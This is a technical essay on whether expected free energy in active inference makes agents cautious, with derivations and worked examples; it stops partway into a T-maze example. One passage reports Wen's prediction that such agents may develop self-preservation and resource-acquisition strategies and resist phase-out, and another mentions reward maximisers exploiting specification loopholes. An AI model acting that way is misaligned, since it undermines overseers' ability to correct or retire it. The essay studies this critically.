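# Risk and Ambiguity in Expected Free Energy: Does Active Inference Make Exploring Agents Cautious?

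## Expected free energy and the claim that it makes agents cautious

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive, learn and act. It emerged from neuroscience in the late 2000s, largely through the work of Karl Friston at University College London. It is part of his broader free energy principle, which holds that an organism survives by keeping its sensations within a hospitable range. In the theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and adjusts its beliefs until the model fits what it has sensed. It also uses the model to score each possible plan by a quantity called expected free energy, or G, and favours plans with low scores. Neuroscientists use the theory to model behaviour, and engineers have begun to build robots and software agents based on it.

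Some proponents argue that, because of what goes into expected free energy (G), an agent that minimises it will be cautious by construction. Such an agent would avoid gambles and disasters without anyone writing in a safety rule. Machines that learn from reward usually need such caution added, so the claim matters if it holds. Judging it takes some care because the two main parts of G are called "risk" and "ambiguity", and economists use both words for other things.

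### An agent in a maze

The usual teaching example is a T-shaped maze. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with four places: the middle (where the agent starts), the two top arms, and the bottom. One top arm pays $1,000 for each step the agent spends there and the other costs it $1,000. The agent does not know which is which, but the colour of a cue at the bottom shows this. The agent has two moves and can go to any of the four places with each.

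The *hidden state* is how the world actually is, including what the agent cannot see. Here it consists of the agent's place and the arm that holds the money, which makes eight possible states. An *observation* is what the agent senses. The agent always sees where it stands; at the bottom it also sees the colour, and in a top arm it receives the win or the loss. A *policy* is a sequence of actions, such as "down, then left", which is one of sixteen in this maze. With ten moves instead of two there would be more than a million policies, which is why this kind of planning can require a lot of computation. Engineers call problems of this form partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and observations give incomplete information about the state.

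The agent's model consists of probabilities for each starting state, for the states each action leads to, and for what the agent will observe in each state. In active inference, an agent's "beliefs" are probability distributions like these, with no further psychological meaning.

Active inference also represents what the agent wants as probabilities. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error from a reward signal, the designer assigns each outcome a number. In active inference, the designer writes a *preference distribution*, which gives high probability to the outcomes or states the agent should bring about. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) liken this to an optimism bias, because the agent's model scores preferred sensations as more likely, and so the plans that lead to them look more plausible. As a biological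 example, they note that humans are born with a strong preference for a body temperature near 37°C. The logarithm of the preference probability serves as a utility. If the maze agent's preferences put 0.9 on winning and 0.1 on losing, the two utilities are −0.105 and −2.303, and only the gap between them matters when the agent compares expected utilities.

### Risk plus ambiguity

The formula for G uses two quantities from information theory. The first, *entropy*, measures how unpredictable a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325 nats, and a two-headed coin has zero.

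*Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how much one distribution differs from another. For each outcome, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights. Suppose a plan gives the maze agent an even chance of winning or losing, and its preferences are the 0.9 and 0.1 above. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.511 nats. It would be zero only if the forecast matched the preferences. The order of the distributions also matters, since swapping them gives 0.368 nats.

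For a policy π, and a single step ahead, expected free energy is then

G(π) = D[Q(s | π) ‖ P(s)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

Q(s | π) is the agent's forecast of the hidden state if it follows the policy, P(s) is the preference distribution, D is the divergence, H is the entropy of the observation o in a given state s, and E is the average over the forecast states. For longer plans, the agent adds up the values for each step.

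The first term is the *risk term*. It is small when a policy is likely to bring about what the agent prefers, in roughly the preferred proportions. The second is the *ambiguity term*, which measures how noisy the agent's observations will be where the policy takes it. At the maze's cue this term is zero, because the colour is always reliable. If the paint had faded so that the agent saw the wrong colour one time in ten, standing there would add 0.325 nats to the score. Da Costa and colleagues (2020) give switching on a light in the dark as an example of reducing ambiguity.

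Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, take low ambiguity to mean that observations are "uniquely informative" about hidden states. This is true only when different states look different. Suppose an agent is looking for hidden money and faces a blank wall that looks the same wherever the money is. The wall has zero ambiguity because the agent knows exactly what it will see, but seeing it tells the agent nothing about where the money is.

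Two versions of the risk term are in use, and *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, compares them. In the *state form*, used above, the agent has preferences over hidden states. In the *outcome form*, it has preferences over observations, and it compares the observations it expects with those it prefers. The ambiguity term is the same in both. The two forms agree when each state always produces its own distinct observation, but they can disagree when sensors are noisy.

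When the agent also has to learn its model, expected free energy includes another term. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, subtract *novelty*, the information a plan is expected to provide about the model's parameters. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) does the same. In the maze, this might be information about how often the cue is wrong. Because novelty is subtracted, a plan that teaches the agent more gets a better score.

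Typically the agent picks each policy with a probability proportional to exp(−G), so it chooses the better of two policies one nat apart about 73% of the time. This matters for caution because a disastrous plan's score must be about 13.8 nats worse than a single alternative's to bring its probability below one in a million. An agent that always executes its most probable action, as in the standard algorithm that Da Costa and colleagues describe in the 2024 paper, does not need such a large gap.

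### Who claims caution, and in what words

That 2024 paper also has the plainest statement of the claim. Da Costa and colleagues write that minimising the risk term leads to "risk-averse decisions that avoid disfavoured courses of events". They call this "a crucial feature for engineering applications where catastrophic consequences are possible" and give robot-assisted surgery as an example. Elsewhere they add algorithmic trading and human-robot interaction.

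The reason they give is that the divergence is weighted by the agent's own forecast, so a policy has a high risk if it puts much probability where the preferences have almost none. Suppose a surgical robot's preferences assign probability 0.999 to a safe operation and 0.001 to an injury. A plan that injures the patient one time in ten has a risk of 0.37 nats. The risk is 2.76 nats if the plan injures the patient half the time, and 6.91 if it always does. Because the risk rises faster than the probability of harm, it is understandable that someone would describe an agent with this objective as careful.

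The authors use "risk aversion" to mean that an agent avoids choices that can bring a large loss, even when gains and losses balance on average. They compare three objectives: expected reward, expected reward plus information gain, and expected free energy. Based on the agents' behaviour in the maze, they attribute risk aversion only to the third. They concede that a designer could get the same behaviour from a reward maximiser by making the punishment slightly larger than the prize. But they object that the size of the adjustment is arbitrary (should a loss of $1,000 count as −1,001 or −1,005?) and that tuning rewards by hand works badly in complex settings. They would rather leave the reward at its true value and have the caution come from the objective.

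But somebody has to choose the numbers in a preference distribution. If the robot's designer had given injury a preference of 0.1 instead of 0.001, the risk of a plan with even odds of injury would be 0.51 nats instead of 2.76. The first thing to settle about the claim is therefore how much of the caution comes from the form of G and how much from the designer's numbers.

An earlier article, *How Active Inference Could Help Revolutionise Robotics* (Da Costa, Lanillos and colleagues, 2022), lists "safer robots" among the expected benefits of active inference. Da Costa and colleagues argue that such a robot keeps resolving its uncertainty through informative actions that also minimise risk, and that engineers get an explicit number for the risk of each plan. They add that a robot unsure of its situation should ask its user for guidance, and that a human can watch the planning and take back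 control. These last two oversight features are sensible, but engineers could add them to many kinds of planner. The article is a perspective piece and describes the application as being in its early days.

More recent engineering work still contrasts active inference with reinforcement learning but emphasizes a different advantage. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) mainly argues that exploration follows from risk, ambiguity and novelty together, whereas other designs tend to add a heuristic or a bonus. This is an argument for a unified architecture, and an agent could have one without being cautious.

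Wen (2025) makes the boldest version of the claim, about artificial general intelligence. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* argues that the drive to minimise surprise (how improbable an observation is under the agent's model) amounts to "a form of 'natural' risk aversion" and makes agents robust when conditions change. Wen contrasts such agents with reward maximisers, which may exploit loopholes in a badly specified reward or explore unsafely. In the proposed system, a large language model would hold an agent's beliefs, preferences and predictions as ordinary sentences that people can read. Many such agents would form a hierarchy, with human values at the top and preferences passing down from level to level.

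Wen's paper proposes a research agenda and reports no test. The agenda centers on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark of grid puzzles, to which Wen would add measures of how well agents respond to correction and how far their preferences drift. Wen calls the predictions hypothetical, and not all of them are reassuring. The agents may develop strategies for preserving themselves and acquiring resources, and Wen wants researchers to watch how obsolete agents behave when they face phase-out. Avoiding surprise also doesn't guarantee caution, because a harm that the agent's model predicts well is surprising only if the designer's preference distribution gives it a low probability.

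### Two vocabularies

In economics, a choice involves *risk* when the chooser knows the odds, as with a fair coin, and *ambiguity* when the chooser doesn't, as with an urn containing an undisclosed mix of red and black balls. *Risk aversion* means preferring a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average payoff, and *ambiguity aversion* means preferring known odds to unknown ones.

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) illustrate risk aversion with two coin flips. One pays 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The other pays 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both average 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Economists usually represent the difference with a utility function in which each extra unit of payoff adds less than the one before. With the square root as utility, a sure 50 has a utility of 7.07, while an even chance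 of 0 or 100 has an expected utility of 5. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, points out that this approach is well studied and principled, which weakens the complaint that a reward maximiser can be made cautious only by arbitrary tuning.

In active inference, "risk" and "ambiguity" do not have their economic meanings. The risk term measures the mismatch between forecast and preferences, and the ambiguity term measures sensor noise. Proponents have sometimes confused these meanings with the economic ones. The 2020 paper by Da Costa and colleagues says that the risk part of G leads to risk-sensitive policies in economics, and the 2024 paper moves from minimising the risk term to risk aversion as a hallmark of prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. The robotics article explains risk as "expected cost", which is a third meaning, since a robot could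 minimise expected cost without accounting for how widely costs vary.

An agent that minimises risk and ambiguity does not necessarily avoid gambles or unknown odds. For example, if the maze agent has preferences of 0.9 for winning and 0.1 for losing, a certain win has a risk term of log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. A gamble that loses one time in ten has a risk term of zero, because the forecast matches the preferences exactly. The risk term alone therefore favours the gamble, although a risk-averse or risk-neutral agent would choose the certain win. The effect shrinks as the preferences sharpen (at 0.999, the risk term for the certain win is only 0.001 nats), but the term still measures distance from a target distribution, which can be spread over several outcomes.

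Under ambiguity, minimizing expected free energy can produce the opposite of caution. Suppose an agent wants to draw a red ball and can choose between two urns. The first holds fifty red balls and fifty black. The second holds either all red or all black, with even odds, and the agent does not know which. Economists would call the second urn ambiguous, and an ambiguity-averse person will avoid it. In the outcome form of expected free energy, with the urn's contents as the hidden state, the risk terms are equal because the chance of red is one half either way. The ambiguity term is 0.693 nats for the first urn, because even someone who knows its contents cannot predict the draw. It is zero for the second, because anyone who knew its contents could predict the draw perfectly. The agent therefore prefers the second urn, and if it chooses in proportion to exp(−G), it will pick that urn two times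 in three. If the second urn's possible compositions were less extreme, this preference would be weaker but would not reverse.

A state can be unambiguous and still dangerous. Da Costa and colleagues compare the effect of the ambiguity term to looking for lost keys under the streetlight because that is where one can see. A cliff edge in full daylight has very little ambiguity, so only the preferences can keep the agent away from it.

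### The pull towards the unknown

G also includes a reward for exploration, which can work against caution. Minimizing G is approximately the same as seeking both preferred outcomes and information gain, the amount by which the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. Sajid and colleagues show that without preferences, the agent simply seeks the most informative experiment. Proponents count this curiosity as a strength because it sends the maze agent to look at the cue, but the reward for information gain does not distinguish harmless experiments from dangerous ones. Even the risk term can encourage exploration. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), simulated agents without intermediate goals leaned towards action sequences they had seldom tried. They could not tell where those sequences led, so their forecasts spread over many states,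 which can match the preferences more closely than a confident forecast of failure. A separate penalty for poorly predicted sequences offset part of the effect.

"Cautious" could thus mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A cautious agent might avoid spread in outcomes, taking a sure payoff over a gamble with the same average. It might avoid unknown odds, although the chance to gain information could instead draw an agent towards them. Or it might avoid actions that cannot be undone. This last kind of caution matters most in an operating theatre, but neither the risk term nor the ambiguity term represents it. In some versions of the maze the top arms are traps, so an agent that enters the wrong one stays there and cannot use what it learns.

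## What the algebra shows: caution and curiosity in one formula

Work on caution tends to present expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity, while work on curiosity tends to present it as a balance between reaching goals and gaining information. In the outcome form, where the agent has preferences over observations, the two expressions are equal for every policy. The short proof shows which parts of G can make an agent avoid a gamble.

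### From risk and ambiguity to goals and information

For one step ahead, the outcome form is

G(π) = D[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

Q(o | π) is the agent's forecast of its observations under policy π, and P(o) is its preference distribution over them.

The risk term is the average of log Q(o | π) − log P(o), weighted by the forecast, and the first half of this average is minus the entropy of the forecast:

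risk = −H[Q(o | π)] − E[log P(o)]

Adding the ambiguity term and grouping the two entropies gives

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − (H[Q(o | π)] − E[H[P(o | s)]])

The first entropy in the brackets measures how unpredictable the observation is in total, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew the state. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the state, which is the part an observation can reduce.

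This difference equals the information gain, the expected change in the agent's beliefs. Bayes' rule states that Q(s | o, π) / Q(s | π) = P(o | s) / Q(o | π). The average logarithm of the left side is the expected divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the observation. The average logarithm of the right side is the difference in brackets. Therefore

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − information gain

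*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives both expressions and proves in an appendix that they are equal. Champion and colleagues also prove this, using Bayes' rule in the same way.

The cancellation happens between the two entropies. The risk term contains minus the entropy of the predicted observations, so if two policies have the same expected log-preference, the one with more varied observations has the lower risk. Because the agent minimises G, the risk term on its own favours that policy. The ambiguity term then adds back the part of the entropy that is only sensor noise, leaving the part that carries information.

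*On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models* (Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, 2021) illustrates the difference with an agent in a windy arena, where gusts disturb its sensor. An agent that seeks unpredictable observations heads for the wind, while one that seeks information gain prefers calmer spots, because taking more measurements in the wind doesn't make it any weaker.

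Parr (2020), in *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, calls goal-seeking and exploration "overlapping as opposed to additive", since the entropy of the predicted observations belongs to both. So if a designer doubles the weight on the risk term to make an agent more careful, the entropies no longer cancel, and the new objective contains an extra bonus for observations that the agent cannot predict. Doubling the log-preferences instead would penalize bad outcomes more heavily without adding this bonus.

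### What the outcome form does with a gamble

If the agent knows the hidden state, any remaining unpredictability is pure chance, so the information gain is zero and G reduces to −E[log P(o)]. G has no separate penalty for noise, which raises G only when it produces observations the agent does not want or hides information the agent could otherwise have gained.

This also changes the choice between a certain win and the gamble that the risk term favoured, which loses one time in ten under preferences of 0.9 and 0.1. If the loss is pure chance, the ambiguity term adds 0.325 nats to the gamble's score, and the agent takes the certain win, which has a lower score of 0.105. If instead an unknown hidden state determines the result and the outcome reveals that state, the ambiguity is zero, the gamble scores zero, and the agent takes it. The two cases have the same odds and payoffs and differ only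 in where the model locates the uncertainty.

For gambles of pure chance, G is linear in the log-preferences, just as expected utility is linear in utilities. Any aversion to these gambles therefore comes from how the designer turns payoffs into log-preferences, just as an economist sets the attitude to risk by choosing a utility function. If the preference probability is proportional to exp(payoff), the log-preference is linear in payoff and the agent is indifferent between a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100. With exp(√payoff), the agent takes the sure 50. With exp(payoff²), it takes the gamble. Engineers often use a bell-shaped preference around a target. Its log-preference falls with the square of the distance from the target, so large misses are penalized disproportionately and the agent dislikes spread.

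The information term cannot make an agent averse to gambles either, because information gain is never negative. A certain outcome gives no information, so its expected free energy is exactly −log P(o), while that of a gamble is −E[log P(o)] or lower. The outcome-form agent minimises this quantity, so it takes any gamble over a sure thing that an agent maximising only expected log-preference would take, and it may take some that the simpler agent refuses. It is therefore at most as cautious, in the economic sense, as an ordinary expected-utility agent whose utilities are the same log-preferences.

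In the T-maze of Da Costa and colleagues, the log-preferences are proportional to the dollar amounts, so an even chance of winning or losing $1,000 has the same expected log-preference as getting $0 for certain. The outcome form therefore gives an agent no reason to avoid that gamble. But the 2024 paper uses the state form, so this result does not settle its claim.

### Preferences over hidden states

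The state form has the same ambiguity term, but its risk term compares forecast states with preferred states. Expanding the divergence as before gives

G(π) = −E[log P(s)] − H[Q(s | π)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

Here the entropy of the states counts in the agent's favour and the entropy of the observations counts against it, so the two no longer cancel as they did in the outcome form.

The two forms can be compared if their preferences describe the same wishes. The usual way to ensure this is to start from preferences over states and work out which observations they would produce through the agent's own sensors, so that P(o, s) = P(o | s)P(s). Now take the divergence between the forecast of states and observations together, Q(o, s | π), and this joint preference, and split it in two ways. Splitting by state first gives the risk over states and nothing else, because the forecast and the preferences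 share the same sensor model. Splitting by observation first gives the risk over observations plus a remainder. Since both are the same number,

D[Q(s | π) ‖ P(s)] = D[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)] + E[D[Q(s | o, π) ‖ P(s | o)]]

The remainder is an average of divergences, so it is never negative, and the state form is never smaller than the outcome form. Each divergence compares two beliefs about the hidden state after an observation. The first is the agent's actual belief, given the policy it followed. The second is the belief it would hold after the same observation if it assumed that states occur as often as it would like. If each observation identifies the state exactly, the two beliefs are the same and the remainder is zero.

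The gap appears when sensors are noisy. Suppose the agent knows for certain that it is in its favourite state, but the sensor there is unreliable. An observer who assumes the preferred distribution may well conclude from a bad reading that the agent is somewhere else, and the state form includes a penalty for this discrepancy. The scores of two equally preferred states therefore differ by the difference in their sensor noise, even if the agent already knows where it is and doesn't need the sensor.

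The table sets out how each form treats unpredictability, over and above the expected log-preference.

| What the agent cannot predict | Outcome form | State form |
|---|---|---|
| The observation, though it knows the state | No effect | Penalty equal to the entropy of the noise |
| The state, which the observation will reveal | Bonus equal to the entropy of the state | The same bonus |
| The state, which the observation will not reveal | No effect | Bonus equal to the entropy of the state |

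In the state form, an agent avoids noisy sensors but is drawn to gambles between hidden states. It gets the bonus for such a gamble even if it will never learn the outcome. Champion and colleagues describe this part of the formula as keeping options open. A person who prefers a sure payoff would call it a taste for gambling, although the agent's preferences can outweigh the bonus if they are sharp enough.

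The ambiguity penalty produces the streetlight effect, which Da Costa and colleagues describe and acknowledge as a bias. Suppose an agent can look for its keys on a lit patch of pavement or a dark one. In the light, what it sees depends only on whether the keys are there, so the ambiguity is close to zero. In the dark, it may miss keys that are present or mistake a bottle top for them, and the ambiguity can approach 0.693 nats for a yes-or-no observation. The agent searches the lit patch unless the dark one scores better on risk by more than the difference in ambiguity. In the state form, the lit patch keeps its advantage even if the agent knows it is empty, whereas in the outcome form, a patch known to be empty offers no information and gains no advantage from being well lit.

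A preference for good visibility is useful to a robot that might otherwise drive into fog, but it doesn't steer the robot away from a danger in plain view. The derivation of the ambiguity penalty also has a problem. The 2024 paper derives G for a "precise agent", one that responds deterministically to its environment, and in the derivation the full course of external states fixes both the agent's observations and its actions. But if states fix observations, the entropy of observations given states is zero for every policy, so no place is more ambiguous than another. In the T-maze, for example, the agent's place and the position of the money together determine what it sees. The formula therefore gives zero ambiguity in all four places, including the middle, which the paper treats as more ambiguous than the others.

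Champion and colleagues report that Friston and co-workers made a similar argument in 2023 about systems with almost no random fluctuations. Friston and co-workers accept that ambiguity is redundant in describing such systems, but keep it in applications so that the agent seeks out unambiguous conditions. That may be a sensible design decision, but it means engineers add the ambiguity penalty on purpose, which weakens the contrast with reward designs that need an added bonus or penalty.

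### Outcomes with almost no preference

Da Costa and colleagues base their argument for risk aversion mainly on the order of the two distributions in the risk term. An outcome with forecast probability q and preference probability p contributes q × log(q/p) to the divergence. If p is zero and q is not, the contribution is infinite. Statisticians call this order *zero-forcing*, because the total stays finite only if the first distribution gives zero probability to everything the second excludes. If the order were reversed, a forbidden outcome would be penalized only indirectly, for taking probability away from the outcomes the agent wants, and the large penalty would fall on failing to cover some preferred outcome.

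Da Costa and colleagues call this zero-forcing behaviour "mode matching". If the preferences have two separate peaks and the available policies can cover only one, the agent settles on one peak instead of spreading its forecast over the unwanted outcomes between them.

Giving an outcome a preferred probability of exactly zero imposes a hard constraint, but the constraint works only if at least one policy is certain to avoid that outcome. If every plan for an operation carries some tiny chance of injury, every plan scores infinity and the agent cannot rank them. Designers therefore have to use small positive numbers, so the penalty is finite and is multiplied by the outcome's probability under the policy.

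The logarithm also grows slowly. A preference of one in a million corresponds to 13.8 nats, and one in a billion to only 20.7. If a plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outcome to which the designer gave a preference of one in a billion, that outcome adds about 0.014 nats to the risk. Settling an even two-way question provides 0.693 nats of information, about fifty times as much. For the outcome to add even one nat, its preference probability would have to be around 1 in 10⁴³⁷. The T-maze preferences are this extreme, with 1,000 nats between a win and a neutral outcome and another 1,000 between neutral and a loss. The caution of an agent with such preferences is a poor guide to the behavior of one whose designer writes 0.001 for "very bad".

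The divergence also does not penalise danger more than expected utility would. The surgical robot, for example, has a preference of 0.001 for injury. If it simply maximised expected log-preference, it would assign penalties of 0.69, 3.45 and 6.91 nats to plans with a 10%, 50% and 100% chance of injury. The corresponding risk terms are 0.37, 2.76 and 6.91 nats. Risk rises more than proportionally with the probability of injury because the entropy in the divergence lowers it at intermediate probabilities. If the injuries are observations that occur by pure chance, the ambiguity term cancels this reduction and makes the total linear in the probability again. If they are hidden states, the reduction remains, and the state-form agent with clear sensors penalises a possible injury less than the plain utility maximiser does.

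### Which formula is the definition?

Since the two forms treat gambles and noise differently, it matters which one an author means by expected free energy. Champion and colleagues examine four formulas that the literature treats as versions of one quantity:

- risk over observations plus ambiguity;
- expected log-preference over observations plus information gain, with signs reversed;
- risk over states plus ambiguity;
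- minus the entropy of the forecast states, plus an "expected energy", which is the average of −log P(o, s) over the forecast.

They then look for a single definition, or root, from which an author could derive all four.

If the preferences share the agent's sensor model, the first two versions are equal, the last two are equal, and the first pair is never larger than the second. If the root is the risk over observations plus ambiguity, all four versions can be recovered, although the state versions appear only as upper bounds. But Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification for this root in the literature. If the root is the risk over states plus ambiguity, a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston provides a justification, which starts from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states. But only the two state versions follow from this root, because the observation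 versions are lower bounds on it, and a policy that minimises a lower bound need not minimise the quantity itself.

Champion and colleagues state that minimising the upper bound will also minimise G, but this does not follow for a choice between particular plans. The gap between the bound and G varies from plan to plan, so the two forms can rank the same plans in opposite orders, as they do when the better plan for observations passes through a noisy state.

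A further conflict arises when a designer wants to state preferences over both observations and states. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states, two observations, and a sensor that reports the right state 60% of the time. Suppose the designer wants the first observation 80% of the time. Even an agent that was always in the first state would get that observation only 60% of the time, so no preferences over states are consistent with this target. Solving the equations gives state "probabilities" of 2 and −1. With this sensor, only observation preferences between 40% and 60% are consistent with any preferences over states.

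The same thing would happen with a safety alarm that gives a false reading one time in a hundred. If a designer set the preference for hearing the alarm at one in a thousand, no preference over the actual level of danger could express it. Arbitrary observation preferences are safe only if each state produces its own distinct observation. When observation and state are the same, all four formulas agree.

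Champion and colleagues also identify a problem in some older derivations, which assume that the preference distribution shares both the agent's sensor model and its beliefs about states after each observation. By Bayes' rule, the preferences over states must then equal the agent's ordinary prior over states, so the agent can only want what it already expects.

Engineers can still build working agents with either form. Champion and colleagues consider state preferences safer when both kinds are involved, but note that they are hard to write for agents based on deep neural networks, where the hidden states are learned in training and their meaning may be unclear. Observation preferences are often more practical. For an agent that uses them, the ambiguity penalty described by Da Costa and colleagues is not a separate source of caution, because the noise cancels.

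### A free energy without curiosity

Proponents have often presented G as an extension of free energy to the future. When an agent perceives, it minimises its *variational free energy*, which is a score for its current beliefs. This score is the average of log Q(s | o) − log P(o, s) over those beliefs, and it is an upper bound on surprise. Proponents argue that an agent that always minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and will therefore choose policies with low future free energy.

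Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked this step and found that it does not lead to G. They kept the formula for current free energy and averaged it over the observations a policy is expected to bring, and called the result the *free energy of the future*. Next to G it looks like this:

free energy of the future = E[log Q(s | o, π) − log P(o, s)]

expected free energy = E[log Q(s | π) − log P(o, s)]

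The two lines differ only in whether the first belief takes the new observation into account. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the average of log Q(s | o, π) − log Q(s | π), which is the information gain. G is therefore the free energy of the future minus the information gain. In the decomposition by Millidge and colleagues, the information gain adds to the free energy of the future, so an agent that minimised that free energy would pursue its goals while "trying to explore as little as possible". They conclude that the curiosity in G is built into its definition. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, as free energy is in perception, whereas G normally lies below the expected surprise.

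How strongly this objective discourages exploration depends on how the designer completes the joint preferences P(o, s). If they consist of preferences over observations combined with the agent's own beliefs about states, as in the outcome form, the information terms cancel and the free energy of the future is just −E[log P(o)]. Such an agent maximises expected log-preference and is indifferent to information. With preferences over states, the result is

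D[Q(s | π) ‖ P(s)] + H[Q(o | π)]

The entropy of everything the agent expects to observe has replaced the ambiguity term, whether that entropy comes from sensor noise or from ignorance of the state. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by avoiding the unpredictable, and some researchers have since used the free energy of the future as a safety measure. However, the agent also avoids observations that would teach it something. Millidge and colleagues treat the two ways of completing the preferences as mathematically equivalent for G, but the inequality of Champion and colleagues shows that this is true only when the gap between the forms is zero.

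To keep exploration, Millidge and colleagues proposed another objective, the *free energy of the expected future*. It is the divergence between the agent's joint forecast of states and observations and its joint preferences over them. It has the same information term as G but subtracts the ambiguity, so the agent is also attracted to states with unpredictable observations. They describe this as an additional exploratory drive. It also makes the agent less cautious, because only the risk term is left and the agent will give up preferred outcomes for noise as though it were information.

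A later paper, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, tries to justify G better by deriving it from an ordinary variational free energy. Its theorem requires the modeller to add a prior for the agent's preferences and "epistemic priors" for its exploration. The resulting objective is the expected G of the agent's policies plus a penalty for changing its beliefs. This gives G a consistent derivation, but the agent's curiosity still comes from priors that the modeller has to add and could leave out.

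### When ambiguity is a constant

In one very common kind of model, the ambiguity term cannot affect the agent's choice at all. In a *linear Gaussian* model, the next hidden state is a matrix times the present one plus Gaussian noise, and the observation is another matrix times the state plus Gaussian noise of fixed size. Engineers use such models widely in control, with the Kalman filter as the standard method for estimating the state. The ambiguity of n sensor readings with noise covariance Σ is

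½ (n log 2π + log |Σ| + n)

The policy does not appear in this expression. Koudahl and colleagues confirmed this by scoring eight possible actions in two small two-dimensional problems, and the ambiguity was 2.84 nats every time. G therefore ranks policies by risk alone, as in an established engineering method called *KL control*. This holds however complicated the dynamics are, even if a neural network represents them, provided the observations stay linear with fixed Gaussian noise.

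Koudahl and colleagues go further and conclude that active inference agents in these models have no exploratory drive "under any circumstances". That is too strong, as their own results show. In one experiment, an agent could multiply its position by one, two, three or four, and wanted to reach a target at three times its starting position. Multiplying by three would land it on the target on average, but would also magnify its uncertainty. The agent preferred to multiply by two and stop short. This looks like caution, and it comes from the bell-shaped preferences, which penalize a wide spread around the target.

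Multiplying by two also beat staying put, though, even though the expected log-preference was −5.27 nats for both. The difference came entirely from information gain, which was 1.79 nats for the move and 1.10 for staying. With constant ambiguity, the information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus a fixed number, so it remains part of the risk term. Koudahl and colleagues note that their result appears only when one writes G as risk plus ambiguity. More spread in the agent's forecast then raises the risk if the forecast is wider than the preferred distribution and lowers it if the forecast is narrower. An agent that could land exactly on target every time would therefore score worse than one that missed as often as its preferences specify.

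The exploratory drive disappears if an action only shifts the average position and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, links this to *certainty equivalence*, a term from control theory for controllers that treat their best estimate of the state as though it were the truth. An active inference agent of this kind, with bell-shaped preferences, steers towards its goal in the same way whether its position estimate is accurate to a centimetre or to ten metres. Its uncertainty adds the same amount to the score of every action, so the agent has no reason to slow down or check its position.

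Corva shows that a small change to the sensor model restores the missing terms. Suppose the noise variance is 1 + x², so that the sensor gets worse as the agent moves away from zero. In a one-dimensional example, the agent can stay at zero, where the variance is 1, or move to 2, where it is 5. Staying gives an information gain of 0.55 nats and moving gives 0.17, a difference of 0.38. (The calculation evaluates the noise at the agent's predicted average position, a standard approximation.) Ambiguity is 0.80 nats higher at 2, but the greater spread of predicted observations there offsets 0.42 of this. The outcome form counts the remaining 0.38 in favour of staying, while the state form counts the full 0.80.

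Corva's motivating example is a sensor that loses accuracy with distance, so the agent improves its estimate by walking closer, as a person does to read a sign. If the object being sensed is a hazard, the same term gives the agent a reason to approach it.

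## Small decisions worked by hand

The outcome form and the state form often differ by only a nat or two, and the algebra alone does not show whether that difference would change what an agent does. The six small decisions below give some idea of whether it would. The arithmetic is original, except for figures credited to a named author, and readers can check it with a pocket calculator.

### Holding a temperature

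An agent has to keep an incubator at 37°C. Its designer writes the preference for thermometer readings as a bell curve centred on 37 with a variance of 1. The agent can choose between three heaters. The readings average 37 with all three, but their variances are 4, 1 and 0.25.

Suppose the air stays at 37 and the scatter in the readings comes from the thermometer built into each heater. For readings with variance v, the risk is ½(v − 1 − log v) and the ambiguity is ½(1 + log 2π + log v). The log v terms cancel, so G is v/2 plus a constant of 0.919. Without the constant, the heaters score 2, 0.5 and 0.125. The agent picks the heater with the lowest score, which has the steadiest readings.

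Now suppose the thermometers are all equally accurate, with a tiny error, and the air temperature varies instead. The readings have the same distribution as before, but the ambiguity is now the same for every heater, so only the risk differs. The scores are 0.81, 0 and 0.32, and the agent picks the middle heater. A much steadier heater, with a variance of 0.01, would score 1.81, worse than all three, because the agent learns almost nothing from reading the thermometer when the incubator is very steady.

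The designer can avoid this by narrowing the preference. With a preferred standard deviation of 0.1°C, the best heater scores 0 and the one with a variance of 0.25 scores 10.4. But the preference then has to describe the spread the designer hopes for, which may be much narrower than the range the eggs can survive.

If the designer instead sets preferences over the air temperature itself, as in the state form, a bad thermometer matters much less. Increasing its standard deviation from 1°C to 10°C raises the agent's expected free energy by 2.3 nats. In the outcome form the difference is 49.5 nats, because a wildly inaccurate reading counts as heavily as an overheated incubator.

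### The T-maze

Da Costa and colleagues base their claim of risk aversion on the T-maze with the $1,000 prize and the $1,000 loss. They report that the active inference agent visits the cue first because staying in the middle or going to the bottom is safer than entering an arm that may hold the loss.

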